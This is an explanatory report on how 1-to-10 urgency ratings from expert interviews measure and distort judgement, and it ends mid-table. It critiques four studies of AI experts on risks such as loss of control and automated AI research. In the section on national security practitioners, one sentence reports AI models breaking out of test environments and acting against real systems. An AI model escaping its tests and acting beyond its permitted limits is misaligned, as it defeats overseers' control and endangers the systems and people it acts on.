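# What 1-to-10 urgency ratings from expert interviews reveal and distort

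## What does a 1-to-10 urgency rating measure?

An urgency rating is a number, usually from 1 to 10, that a person gives to show how soon they think a problem needs action. Interviewers ask for one because conversations are hard to compare. A researcher who interviews twenty specialists for an hour each has twenty transcripts full of conditions and digressions. Ending each interview with "How urgent is this, from 1 to 10?" also gives the researcher twenty numbers to compare and average. Busy officials often read only the average.

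Asking for a 1-to-10 urgency rating is about the simplest form of expert elicitation, which uses planned procedures to get expert judgements that others can compare and combine. Researchers use elicitation when there is little data, such as when they estimate the risk of a disaster that a new technology has not yet caused. More careful versions define every term, ask for probabilities and question experts in several rounds. With the urgency rating, each expert must decide what counts as urgent, over what period, and what separates a 6 from a 7.

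### From the question to the number

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a survey question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and select a response.

Suppose an interviewer asks a security researcher how urgent it is to stop thieves from copying the files that make up a trained AI system. The researcher first has to interpret the question, deciding whether it means urgent for governments or for AI companies, and whether to compare the problem with other security problems or with everything else on a minister's desk. The researcher then recalls some of what they know. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat this recall as a kind of sampling that overrepresents the most accessible beliefs, so a break-in from last week's news may come to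 mind instead of a more telling case from three years ago. Next, the researcher weighs the recalled items and combines them, perhaps by something like averaging. Finally, the researcher turns the judgement into a number from 1 to 10, and may adjust it to be consistent with an earlier answer or to avoid sounding alarmist.

Vague wording distorts answers early in this process. In an experiment that Tourangeau and Rasinski report, people were asked whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill in the US Congress. Of those asked straight after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured it, compared with 12.5% of those asked after neutral questions. Apparently people who didn't know the bill took it for an anti-inflation measure. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was. "Urgent" is a familiar word, but a loose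 one, and an expert may interpret it based on whatever the conversation has just been about. An interviewer can easily guard against this with a one-sentence definition.

The four steps come from work on surveys of the public, where people answer quickly and often care little. An expert in an hour-long interview has more time and more reason to think. But people with settled views can retrieve a finished verdict without going back to the beliefs behind it. Someone who has lectured on a risk for ten years may have "that's a 9" ready before the interviewer finishes the sentence, and then the preceding hour of reasoning has little effect on the number. Thirty years on, Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the four-step model useful, with additions to cover people's motivation and the social side of an interview.

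### Urgency and its neighbours

Several different judgements can produce the same rating of 8. For an old dam above a town, severity is how much harm a failure would do, such as drowning thousands of people, and probability is the chance that the dam fails. Importance is how much is at stake, whenever anyone deals with the problem. For a risk, one common way to estimate importance is to multiply probability by severity. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring, and engineers may or may not know how to strengthen the wall. Urgency is about whether work has to start this spring or could just as well start in three years, which none of the other four judgements settles.

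Some researchers ask about these things separately. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 experts judge areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. For importance, the experts rated on a five-step scale how far they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than 10 billion dollars of economic damage. This measures the benefit of solving a problem, which is a little narrower than the stakes. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that about 10 million dollars more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The experts rated eight areas, including access control and supply-chain integrity, as highly important but not tractable on that budget. One overall number would have put such areas somewhere in the middle, and readers could not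 have seen why.

Even a rating of severity alone can hide how likely experts think the worst outcomes are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They had experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, each with a written description, from negligible to catastrophic, because a single estimate hides an expert's uncertainty. AI with dangerous capabilities and competitive races between developers ended with the same mean severity over five years, 3.49 out of 5. Yet the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is only suggestive, but the means alone don't show it.

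Treating urgency as a cost of delay makes it precise. Project managers use the term for the harm lateness does to an organisation, including the lost revenue, lost opportunity and increased risk listed in the Project Management Institute's *Disciplined Agile* guidance. For a risk, the cost of delay is the harm that people could prevent by acting now but not by acting later. If V(t) is the harm that action begun after t years can still prevent, the cost of waiting t years is V(0) − V(t).

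Suppose one risk carries 100 units of expected harm, and people can deal with it just as well in two years as today. Another carries 40 units, half of which becomes unavoidable after two years. Waiting two years adds no harm from the larger risk but 20 units from the smaller one, so the smaller risk is more urgent even though the larger is more important. Urgency matters most to someone choosing which risk to handle first. If a team can handle one risk at a time, and each takes two years, starting with the smaller risk prevents 40 + 100 = 140 units of harm, while starting with the larger prevents 100 + 20 = 120. If the team will only ever handle one, it should choose the larger risk.

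Urgency depends on the length of the delay, though. The 100-unit risk in the example could become hopeless in year ten, and then a ten-year delay would lose 100 units and reverse the order of urgency. Unless the interviewer specifies the period, an expert who thinks in decades and a colleague who thinks in months can agree on every fact and still give different ratings. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, without rating urgency separately. In the online discussion *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, the commenter Charlie Guthmann argued that tractability and scale depend on time. On that view, urgency is just how fast those quantities get worse.

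Other definitions are in use, and they don't always agree with this one. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as risk times urgency. Risk is probability times damage, and urgency is τ/T, the reaction time τ over the time T left to avoid a bad outcome. If a response takes three years and twelve remain, urgency is 0.25. If only two remain it is 1.5, and anything above 1 means that people have lost control. Below 1, a higher ratio means less room for waiting, much as one would want. Above 1 the two definitions part company: once prevention is impossible, another year of waiting may lose nothing, yet τ/T goes on growing as T shrinks. (Lenton and colleagues think that control over climate tipping may already be gone. They add that people may still be able to slow the damage, which leaves a real cost of delay.)

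The technical report for the UK's fourth independent climate risk assessment includes an official urgency rating, which Jaroszweski, Dawson and colleagues explain in *Chapter 1*. Experts score the magnitude of each risk, allowing for protective measures already under way or planned, and their confidence in the evidence. A matrix converts the two scores into one of six categories of urgency for extra action within five years. A very large risk with good evidence gets "Critical action needed" if the harm falls between now and the 2050s, but only "More action needed" if it falls in the 2080s. If the evidence is poor, the earlier cases get "Critical investigation" instead. Anyone can trace how a risk got its category, which isn't possible with an interview rating. However, the matrix is a weak measure of the harm from delay because it ignores how long defences take to build. If they take fifty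 years, work may need to start now to prevent a harm expected in the 2080s.

### Is 8 twice as urgent as 4?

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale ranks things, but the steps between its numbers may not be equal. His classic example is the hardness of minerals, where corundum is 9 and diamond is 10 although diamond is several times harder. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, since the ratio changes when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so eight metres is twice as long as four metres, and the ratio stays the same in feet.

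An urgency rating appears to be ordinal, so the steps between numbers may not be equal. Even if they were, an 8 would not mean twice as much urgency as a 4, because the scale has no true zero. It starts at 1, and nobody has defined 1 as no urgency. If the same ten answers were numbered from 0 to 9, the 8 and the 4 would become 7 and 3, a ratio of about 2.3 instead of 2. The same problem affects the "promise" score that O'Brien and colleagues calculate by multiplying mean importance by mean tractability. It makes little difference there, because their five leading areas keep the same order when 1 is subtracted from every rating.

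Averages have a milder version of the problem. Suppose three experts rate one risk 6, 6 and 6, and another 3, 5 and 8. The means are 6 and 5.3. If the step from 7 to 8 is four times as large as the others, a fairer label for the 8 would be 11, and the means become 6 and 6.3. The order flips even though no expert has changed their mind. The medians, 6 and 5, keep their order however the steps are stretched. Stevens held that, strictly, means should not be used with ordinal scales, but he saw no use in outlawing them because they often lead to fruitful results. Some statisticians reject his classification of scales as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users ignore decades of work in data analysis.

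In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that most people depart only a little from equal steps, and few depart wildly. They also reproduced more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 papers, mostly on wellbeing, and calculated how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn each result. About a quarter of the wellbeing results changed sign under some plausible spacing of the steps, and about 60% did when any spacing that kept the order was allowed. Ratios between estimates were unreliable. For instance, the estimated weight of unemployment relative to income could vary substantially even under plausible spacing. These were not experts rating urgency, so it is unclear how well the findings carry over. If they do, it is safe to read an 8 as more urgent than a 4, fairly safe to treat the steps as roughly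 equal, and unsafe to call the 8 "twice as urgent".

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely ratings agree when they are repeated or given by different people. If an expert rates urgency at 8, then at 5 two weeks later, though nothing relevant has happened in between, the rating has low reliability. The expert's views may not have changed, but a different sample of beliefs may have come to mind, which is why Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that a stable attitude can still produce unreliable answers.

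Validity is how far a rating measures what people say it measures. An expert who takes "urgent" to mean "bad" might give the 100-unit risk a 9 and the 40-unit risk a 5 today, next month and next year. These ratings are perfectly reliable and quite good as ratings of importance, but they rank the two risks in the wrong order for urgency. Asking for the ratings again would never reveal the mistake, though asking the expert what "urgent" meant probably would.

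### What goes into a score

A small model helps to keep these pieces apart. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider reviewers who score items such as conference papers. Reviewer j reports f_j(x_i), where x_i is the value of item i and f_j is an unknown function that only has to increase, so that a better item gets a higher score from the same reviewer. Add some chance variation, and expert j's score for item i is

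s_ij = f_j(x_i) + noise

Here x_i is the expert's underlying judgement of how urgent item i is. The function f_j is that expert's scale use, or how the expert turns a judgement into a number on a given scale. Noise is the part of the rating that would have been different on another day. Of the four steps, interpreting, retrieving and judging produce x_i, and f_j describes selecting a response. Noise can enter at any step, though retrieval is a likely one.

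Wang and Shah give each item one true value, the same for every reviewer. Experts on an open problem may disagree in substance, so x_i can differ between experts, and a stricter notation would add a second index for the expert. A ten-point scale also coarsens f_j, so an expert can judge two risks differently and still rate both 8.

Suppose two experts make the same judgement, x = 6, of the same risk. One is lenient, with f(x) = 5 + x/2, and the other is strict, with f(x) = 1 + x/2. Even without noise, the lenient expert answers 8 and the strict expert answers 4.

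Suppose an interviewer asks five experts, A to E, to rate the urgency of three risks, X, Y and Z, from 1 to 10. The interviewer gets fifteen scores but can't see the judgements behind them, each expert's way of using the scale, or the noise in the ratings.

| Expert | Risk X | Risk Y | Risk Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 4 |

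## What do studies of AI experts ask, and what do they report?

The fifteen scores in that table are invented. Four recent studies have collected real judgements from people who work on AI. None of their headline numbers comes from a question about urgency, but each study can easily leave readers with a view of what is urgent, or at least of what to do first.

This report has already mentioned two of the four studies, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues and the survey of research areas by O'Brien and colleagues. In the third, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers about AI systems that do AI research. In the fourth, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology,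 a think tank.

| Study | Who answered | Headline question | Form of answer | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 25 of 182 invited | How worried are you about automated AI research, compared with other AI risks? | Free conversation, sorted into categories afterwards | 20 of 25 place it among the "most severe and urgent" risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 in all, 34 to 163 for each risk | How severe will the harm from this risk be by 2030? | 100 points spread over five described levels | Five highest means between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 |
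| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 of 350 invited | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | A percentage | Median 33%, middle half from 15% to 75% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 invited | Do you agree that solving this would cut severe harm, and that 10 million dollars would bring real progress? | Five steps of agreement | A ranking of research areas |

### From "how worried" to "most severe and urgent"

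Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could build better AI, which would build better AI again, faster each time. Eight came from conference workshops. The other ten came through the team's own contacts and through earlier interviewees, whom the team asked for names of people who might disagree with them. Eleven of the 25 worked, or had worked, at one of five leading AI companies, and nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Recruiting this way is good for finding people who have thought hard about the subject, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, and Field and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

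Near the end of the interview, interviewers asked how worried the researcher was about the risks of automated AI research, compared with other AI risks. Researchers answered in their own words, without a scale, and could have meant how bad the outcome would be, how likely it was, or how little time remained.

Field read the transcripts and identified the recurring themes alone. For the categories in the paper's charts, the team gave Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one anonymised transcript at a time. Their published sample prompt covers a different question, whether companies would release AI that speeds up research or keep it in-house. In it, they ask Claude for verbatim quotes, a code from 0 to 3 (0 means no clear position) and a note on whether the person stated the view or only implied it. Those are sensible precautions, but the team did not calculate inter-rater reliability, which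 measures how consistently two coders working separately sort the same transcripts, so readers can't tell how many of the 25 would change category under a second coder.

In the abstract, Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the "most severe and urgent" AI risks. In the results section, they describe what looks like the same tally as the number who consider it the primary driver of AI risk. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since someone who ranks it third among twenty risks would fit the first but not the second.

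The category must have been wide, however it was defined. Two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could go on improving itself, and a larger group, mostly academics, accepted the possibility but felt little concern. The larger group had at least three people, so on the natural reading these sceptics account for all five participants outside the 20, and anyone who was moderately worried was counted among the 20. Technical doubts about explosive growth also appear in 16 of the 25 transcripts. At most five of those transcripts can come from people outside the 20, so at least 11 of the 20 people behind the headline had such doubts themselves.

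There is some basis for calling their views "urgent." In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it, and in 18 they saw automated research as amplifying every other AI risk. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." If that's right, there is also less time to prepare for the other risks, which is a reason to start early.

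The same interviewees disagreed, though, about how soon to act. Field and colleagues asked them about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when crossed. A former company researcher worried that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work and lines drawn too late would be useless. A current one expected any threshold fixed in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. People can hold those views and still be very worried. A direct question about how soon governments should act might well have produced a much more even split than 20 to 5.

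Interviewees divided most sharply between companies and universities. Everyone at a leading AI company reported regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself, and most of them saw a fairly clear path to it. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and some had hardly considered the scenario. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail from the inside, while academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises in AI, where raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees added that the companies attract believers, and sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. These explanations don't show who is right, and the interviews are more than a year old; AI has since taken over much more of the work in question. But the figure of 20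 depends on the mix of people interviewed. A team that had interviewed twenty academics and five company researchers would probably have reported a lower share.

Counts from interviews can also mislead because some participants never discuss a given topic. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, McLean (2024) points out that if seven people express a view, the other ten don't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every conversation. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, the danger that one company or country would gain lasting power came up in six transcripts, and nobody knows how many of the other 19 participants would have agreed. (The abstract lists it among the concerns raised most often, although the amplification of other risks came up three times as much.) Rating items have an advantage here, because an interviewer can ask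 all 25 participants about each concern.

### Severity ratings under an "urgent" title

Saeri and colleagues surveyed far more people, 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The team approached 826 experts from its own database or on a colleague's suggestion, and about a fifth of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so no single risk has more than 163 raters. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that specialists may worry most about their own specialty.

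Suppose an expert puts 5 of the 100 points on negligible harm (level 1), 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic (level 5). The expected severity is 0.05×1 + 0.15×2 + 0.30×3 + 0.30×4 + 0.20×5 = 3.45, close to the panel's five highest means. Three risks tie at 3.49 (weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive races), followed by the concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. If the expert moved 5 of the 100 points up one level, the expected severity would rise by 0.05, which equals the gap between the highest and fifth-highest means.

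MIT's business school then published an article on the study, Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. It accurately explains that experts judged the risks by likelihood and severity of harm between 2025 and 2030. The word "urgent" appears only in the title. The closest thing in the text is a remark by Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, that these are the things experts think are "worth paying attention to now". Two months later, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cited the article in a footnote to their national security report, for its finding on which sectors are most vulnerable. The footnote therefore refers to the study by a title about "the most urgent AI risks", although nobody in the study rated urgency.

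The researchers take a similar step, but with more of an argument. In their conclusion they call for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay", because several risks would still carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts. That's reasonable, since a harm that could arrive by 2030 leaves little time. But this is a reason to act on AI risks as a group. The experts used the same five-year period for all 24 risks, so the argument can't show that the five at the top of the severity list are more urgent than the sixth or the twentieth.

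The study's paired estimates of catastrophe come closer to measuring urgency than its average severity ratings do. Experts gave each estimate twice, once for a world that carries on as it is and once for a world that makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive races. The drop roughly measures what action can still prevent if it starts now, which is V(0) in the cost-of-delay formula. It leaves out lesser harms, and different experts may have imagined quite different efforts. Urgency also depends on V(t), but the survey had no scenario in which the same efforts begin later, say in 2028. Estimates for that scenario would have let the researchers rank the risks by how much people lose by waiting. The drops for these two risks are nearly the same, and nobody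 knows which would shrink faster with delay.

### Few people near the middle

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. They recruited through professional networks and personal suggestions, and offered 150 dollars for a survey of more than 70 questions. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87% had worked or were working for the US government. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest filled in an online form, although the foreword describes the results as based on "conversations with over 100 experts". According to the foreword, the team also chose the sample size so that the group would not lean too far in either direction. But a larger sample can't prevent a lean if people who worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation, because inviting more people through the same networks also brings in more of them. The researchers acknowledge in their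 limitations section that the sample may overrepresent such people.

The best-known result is a median of 33% for the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years. Half of the answers lie between 15% and 75%, and they cluster towards the two ends, so few people think the chance is near 33%. A minister who plans for a one-in-three chance is using a number that the optimists find much too high and the pessimists much too low.

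Some of the gap may come from respondents understanding "loss of control" differently. In open comments, several described a gradual process in which people hand over tasks and forget how to do them, while others seem to have meant a more sudden failure. The answers on catastrophe suggest that many respondents' idea of lost control was fairly mild. While 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI outside human control within ten years, only 26% gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

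The other headline finding is that 61% put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That percentage is based on only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. About a quarter of those who answered the question on acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Of the 56, about 25 (45%) chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable one, 9 (16%) chose the same range for both, and 22 (39%) chose a lower one. Because the answers were ranges, such as 1% to under 5%, someone who picked the same range twice might think the risk is 2% and the limit 4%, or the reverse. "At or above" therefore slightly overstates the result, and "above" is wrong for the group as a whole. Yet one appendix heading reads, "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold." Only about 25 people chose a higher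 range, out of the 56 who answered both questions and the 111 in the whole survey.

In discussing their findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pick out three topics partly "for their urgency", and loss of control belongs to the first. They have better grounds for the word than a severity rating would give, because they asked about timing as well as likelihood. The median best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Respondents also named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats (59%). Lenton and colleagues use the ratio of reaction time to time left, which rises if the date is early or institutions are slow. The headline results don't estimate reaction time in years, so a reader can't tell whether the ratio is near 1. The answers also predate most of that summer's news. In late July and August, several companies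 and the UK government's testers disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real systems. The same people might give different numbers today.

### Agreement that became a timetable

O'Brien and colleagues defined their terms more tightly than anyone else here, but they received few responses. They invited mainly people who had written key papers in each field, and 53 of 515 answered, between December 2024 and March 2025. Their 546 assessments average about five for each of the 105 research areas, and the researchers dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings.

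Research on predicting which new abilities appear as AI models grow ranked first. Three people rated its importance, averaging a perfect 5.00, and four rated its tractability, averaging 4.25, which gives it the highest promise score, 21.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance "Neutral", the mean would have dropped to 4.5 and the promise score to about 19.1, and the area would have fallen to a tie for fourth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. The broader pattern, that practical testing and monitoring of AI systems scores higher than theoretical work, rests on many more ratings than any single place in the list.

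An agreement scale also mixes the size of a benefit with confidence in it. Someone who is certain that solving an area's problems would reduce risk modestly can tick "Strongly agree", while someone who sees a fair chance of an enormous reduction and a fair chance of none may only tick "Agree". The second person may expect the larger benefit but gives the lower score.

O'Brien and colleagues make no claim about urgent risks in their ranking, but their advice to funders includes a timetable. For a horizon of zero to two years, they recommend funding independent tests of dangerous capabilities and oversight tools. For two to five years, they recommend larger programmes for the security work that experts had rated important but not tractable. This is sound advice for a funder with 10 million dollars. But if the horizons are supposed to show when work should begin, the order of urgency could be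 backwards. The researchers expect the security problems to need large programmes over several years, and a five-year programme has to start sooner than a one-year programme if people need both by the same date. If the horizons only show how long the work takes, readers can't tell from them which work should start first.

### Studies that ask for a number

Few published interview studies ask for an urgency rating from 1 to 10. Most of the closest studies ask about something else, use a shorter scale, or publish only summaries.

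Some health policy studies come close to using 1-to-10 urgency ratings from interviews. For *Towards comprehensive clinical trials for new tuberculosis drug regimens*, researchers interviewed 50 stakeholders, including officials and donors, and used a level of urgency for each topic. They combined that level with the topic's importance, the number of times people mentioned it and the influence of the most influential person who raised it to get one priority score. A topic can therefore score high because a powerful person raised it. For *Recognising Sepsis as a Health Priority in Sub-Saharan African Country*, interviewees in Gabon used a form to rate how likely certain outcomes were in the next five years, rather than how urgent the issue was, on a labelled scale from 1 to 5.

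In *Pressing Issues for Oral Health Care Access and Quality Improvement During Pregnancy*, a study from Portugal, twelve stakeholders scored how pressing various policy issues were, with 5 as the top score, which is nearly an urgency rating. The table of policy issues gives the mean, lowest and highest score for each, and three issues share a mean of 4.4 and a range from 3 to 5. If all twelve people scored an issue, one 3, five 4s and six 5s would produce those figures, and so would three 3s, one 4 and eight 5s. The second combination would mean that a quarter of the group was lukewarm, rather than one person, and a policymaker would want to know who they are. Among the four AI studies, Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check how the scores behind the means were spread, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues share only anonymous totals.

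Some experts do use a full ten-point scale. For the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), country experts score 64 aspects of government from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) and write an assessment to go with each score. The scores are grouped, and each group has a shared description. On fair political competition, for example, 9 and 10 mean there are no barriers, and 6 to 8 mean there are barriers but they pose no significant obstacle. The scores rate quality, though, so an expert can give a country a 3 without any view on how soon someone must act.

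The closest match to the interviewer's question comes from a railway study. In *Beyond object identification (2024)*, researchers showed train drivers 15 pictures and asked them to rate how dangerous each situation was, on a ten-point scale from "very little" to "very much". They then asked why, and what would make the situation less dangerous. The researchers concluded that any picture could get any rating from 1 to 10, depending on what the driver assumed, because a still picture leaves so much out. Drivers also rated how ambiguous each situation was on a ten-point scale. Some rated whether they knew what was happening, and others rated whether they knew how to react. Many switched between the two from picture to picture, which the researchers could see only because the drivers talked while they scored.

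## Why can the same number mean different things from different experts?

The train drivers scored the same picture differently partly because each imagined a different situation behind it. But two experts can also imagine the same situation, agree on how urgent it is, and still give different numbers because they use the scale differently (the f_j in the first section's formula).

In the invented panel of five experts, A's scores run from 8 to 10 and C's from 3 to 6, but A, B, C and E all rank risk Y first, X second and Z third. These four may hold the same view, with A and B scoring generously and C and E severely. Or A may think all three risks are more urgent than C does. The fifteen scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

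### Generous, severe, extreme and middling raters

A response style is a habit of using a scale in the same way whatever the question. Generous raters give high numbers to almost everything, and severe raters give low ones. Extreme raters favor the ends of the scale, while others rarely leave the middle. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied five such habits in large samples of consumers from 11 countries: agreeing with any statement, disagreeing with any statement, choosing extremes, choosing the midpoint, and answering without regard to the question. They warn that these habits can bias both people's scores and the correlations between scores.

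Differences in scoring habits can easily produce a false correlation. Among A, B, C and E, the scores for X and Z have a correlation above 0.99. An analyst might report that experts who worry about X also worry about Z, when the four may differ only in how high they tend to score.

Experts who give extreme scores have a disproportionate influence on an average. Four of the five experts rate Y one point above X. D gives X a 9 and Y a 1, and that eight-point gap puts X ahead on average, 7.4 to 6.6. If D's views are mild and the extreme scores are a habit, the average ranks X and Y in the wrong order. Dividing each expert's scores by that expert's own spread would reduce D's influence, but it would do so whether the scores came from habit or from a real difference in urgency.

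Habits in using rating scales vary from place to place. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* compared three sets of marketing data from six European countries and found agreeing and extreme answers more common around the Mediterranean than in the north-west. The ratings also didn't match national consumer statistics or what people reported doing, which suggests that southern Europeans weren't simply expressing stronger feelings about the products. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, measured extreme answering in 12,506 consumers from 26 countries and examined how personal background and national culture affect it. Experts may be more careful with numbers than consumers, but the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues spanned 37 countries, and at least some of its members probably brought such habits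 to their ratings.

Differences in how generously experts score do little to distort a ranking of risks when every expert rates every risk. Each expert gives a more urgent risk an equal or higher score, so if the experts agree on the order, adding up their scores preserves it. The ranking can be wrong when different experts rate different risks. Suppose A and B know only about Z, and C and E know only about Y. Z averages 7.5 and Y averages 6.5, so Z looks more urgent, although all four would have put Y first. The averages in the Delphi study could be distorted in the same way, because each risk had its own set of raters.

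Differences in strictness can even make ratings more informative when a designer sets them on purpose. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no ratings on online platforms. If four users all say yes to anything in the top half, counting the yeses sorts the items into two groups. If their cutoffs are instead 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way up, the count sorts the same items into five groups. A platform could vary the cutoffs by asking some users whether an experience was above average and others whether it was their best ever. The gain depends on every item being rated against the same set of cutoffs, which isn't guaranteed when experts choose their own cutoffs and rate different risks.

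### Compared with whom?

Some differences in ratings that look like personal style arise because people compare themselves with different groups. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels a little tall where the average is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet. If both rated their own height from 1 to 10, the shorter man might well give the higher number. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) uses this example to explain the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against those around them. The effect can hide or reverse a real difference between two groups.

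Scholars in many fields describe North Americans as more independent than Japanese people, who put more weight on their ties to a group. Heine and colleagues showed 14 specialists on Japan a standard questionnaire about these traits, and on balance the specialists expected a difference in that direction on all 23 items. Yet of 76 published comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on such questionnaires, only 42 came out the expected way, barely more than half.

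Heine and colleagues then gave three versions of the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, all of whom knew both cultures. When the wording named no comparison group, the expected cultural difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. When the Canadians compared themselves with Japanese people, and the Japanese with North Americans, it accounted for 31%. When people compared themselves with their compatriots, the difference was reversed and accounted for 8%.

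The words "compared to most Japanese" could simply bring out a stereotype, so Heine and colleagues went back to their earlier surveys of about 1,700 people, which had no comparison group in the wording. European Canadians and Asian Canadians differed in the expected direction, as did Japanese people who had and had not spent time in the West. Canadians as a whole and Japanese people as a whole did not differ in that direction. The differences within countries were small, about 4% of the variation, but a shared standard within each country would explain why they appeared when the supposedly larger difference between countries did not.

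Other researchers doubt that the effect matters much. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* compared people's ratings of their own social status with national wealth, using two large international surveys. If people measured themselves only against their compatriots, average ratings should not follow national wealth, but people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. This counts against a strong version of the effect but not necessarily a weaker one, because the correlation would be just as high if every country's average had moved halfway towards the middle. Heine and colleagues never claimed that comparison alone determines ratings. It is also easier to see how rich other countries are than how independent other people feel.

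Urgency has no common unit, so it is probably more like independence than like wealth. Suppose Field and colleagues, who found company researchers and academics far apart, had asked both groups for an urgency rating. A company researcher who finds the risk fairly urgent may feel moderate among colleagues and answer 6, while an academic with the same view may feel alarmist in their department and answer 8. The academics would then look more worried even though the two groups agreed.

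People compare problems with each other, just as they compare colleagues, so an official who handles emergencies every day may give a 5 to a problem that a long-range planner would rate a 9.

### Anchoring vignettes, step by step

Interviewers can't directly observe how an expert uses the scale, but they can ask every expert to rate the same short descriptions of invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same description, differences between the scores for it should come only from how experts use the scale and from chance. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, turned this idea into a method for correcting people's answers.

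The main example concerns political efficacy, or how much say people have in what the government does. Respondents first rated their own say on a five-step scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", then used the same scale to rate five invented people who lack clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win. Jane thinks it is futile to vote for the opposition because the government is certain to win. Moses, who has the least say, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

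King and colleagues tried this on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely called free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans. The correction reversed the order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

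The correction needs only a comparison of each person's answers. Call the person's own score y and put the scores for the J vignettes in order, from z_1 to z_J. The corrected category C is then:

- 1 if y is below z_1
- 2 if y equals z_1
- 3 if y lies between z_1 and z_2
- and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y is above z_J

One vignette gives three categories, two give five, and five give eleven.

When experts rate urgency, they score a real risk instead of themselves. Suppose two new experts, F and G, both give risk X a 7. The interviewer then asks them to rate a mild vignette and a more pressing one.

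| Expert | Mild vignette | Pressing vignette | Risk X | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
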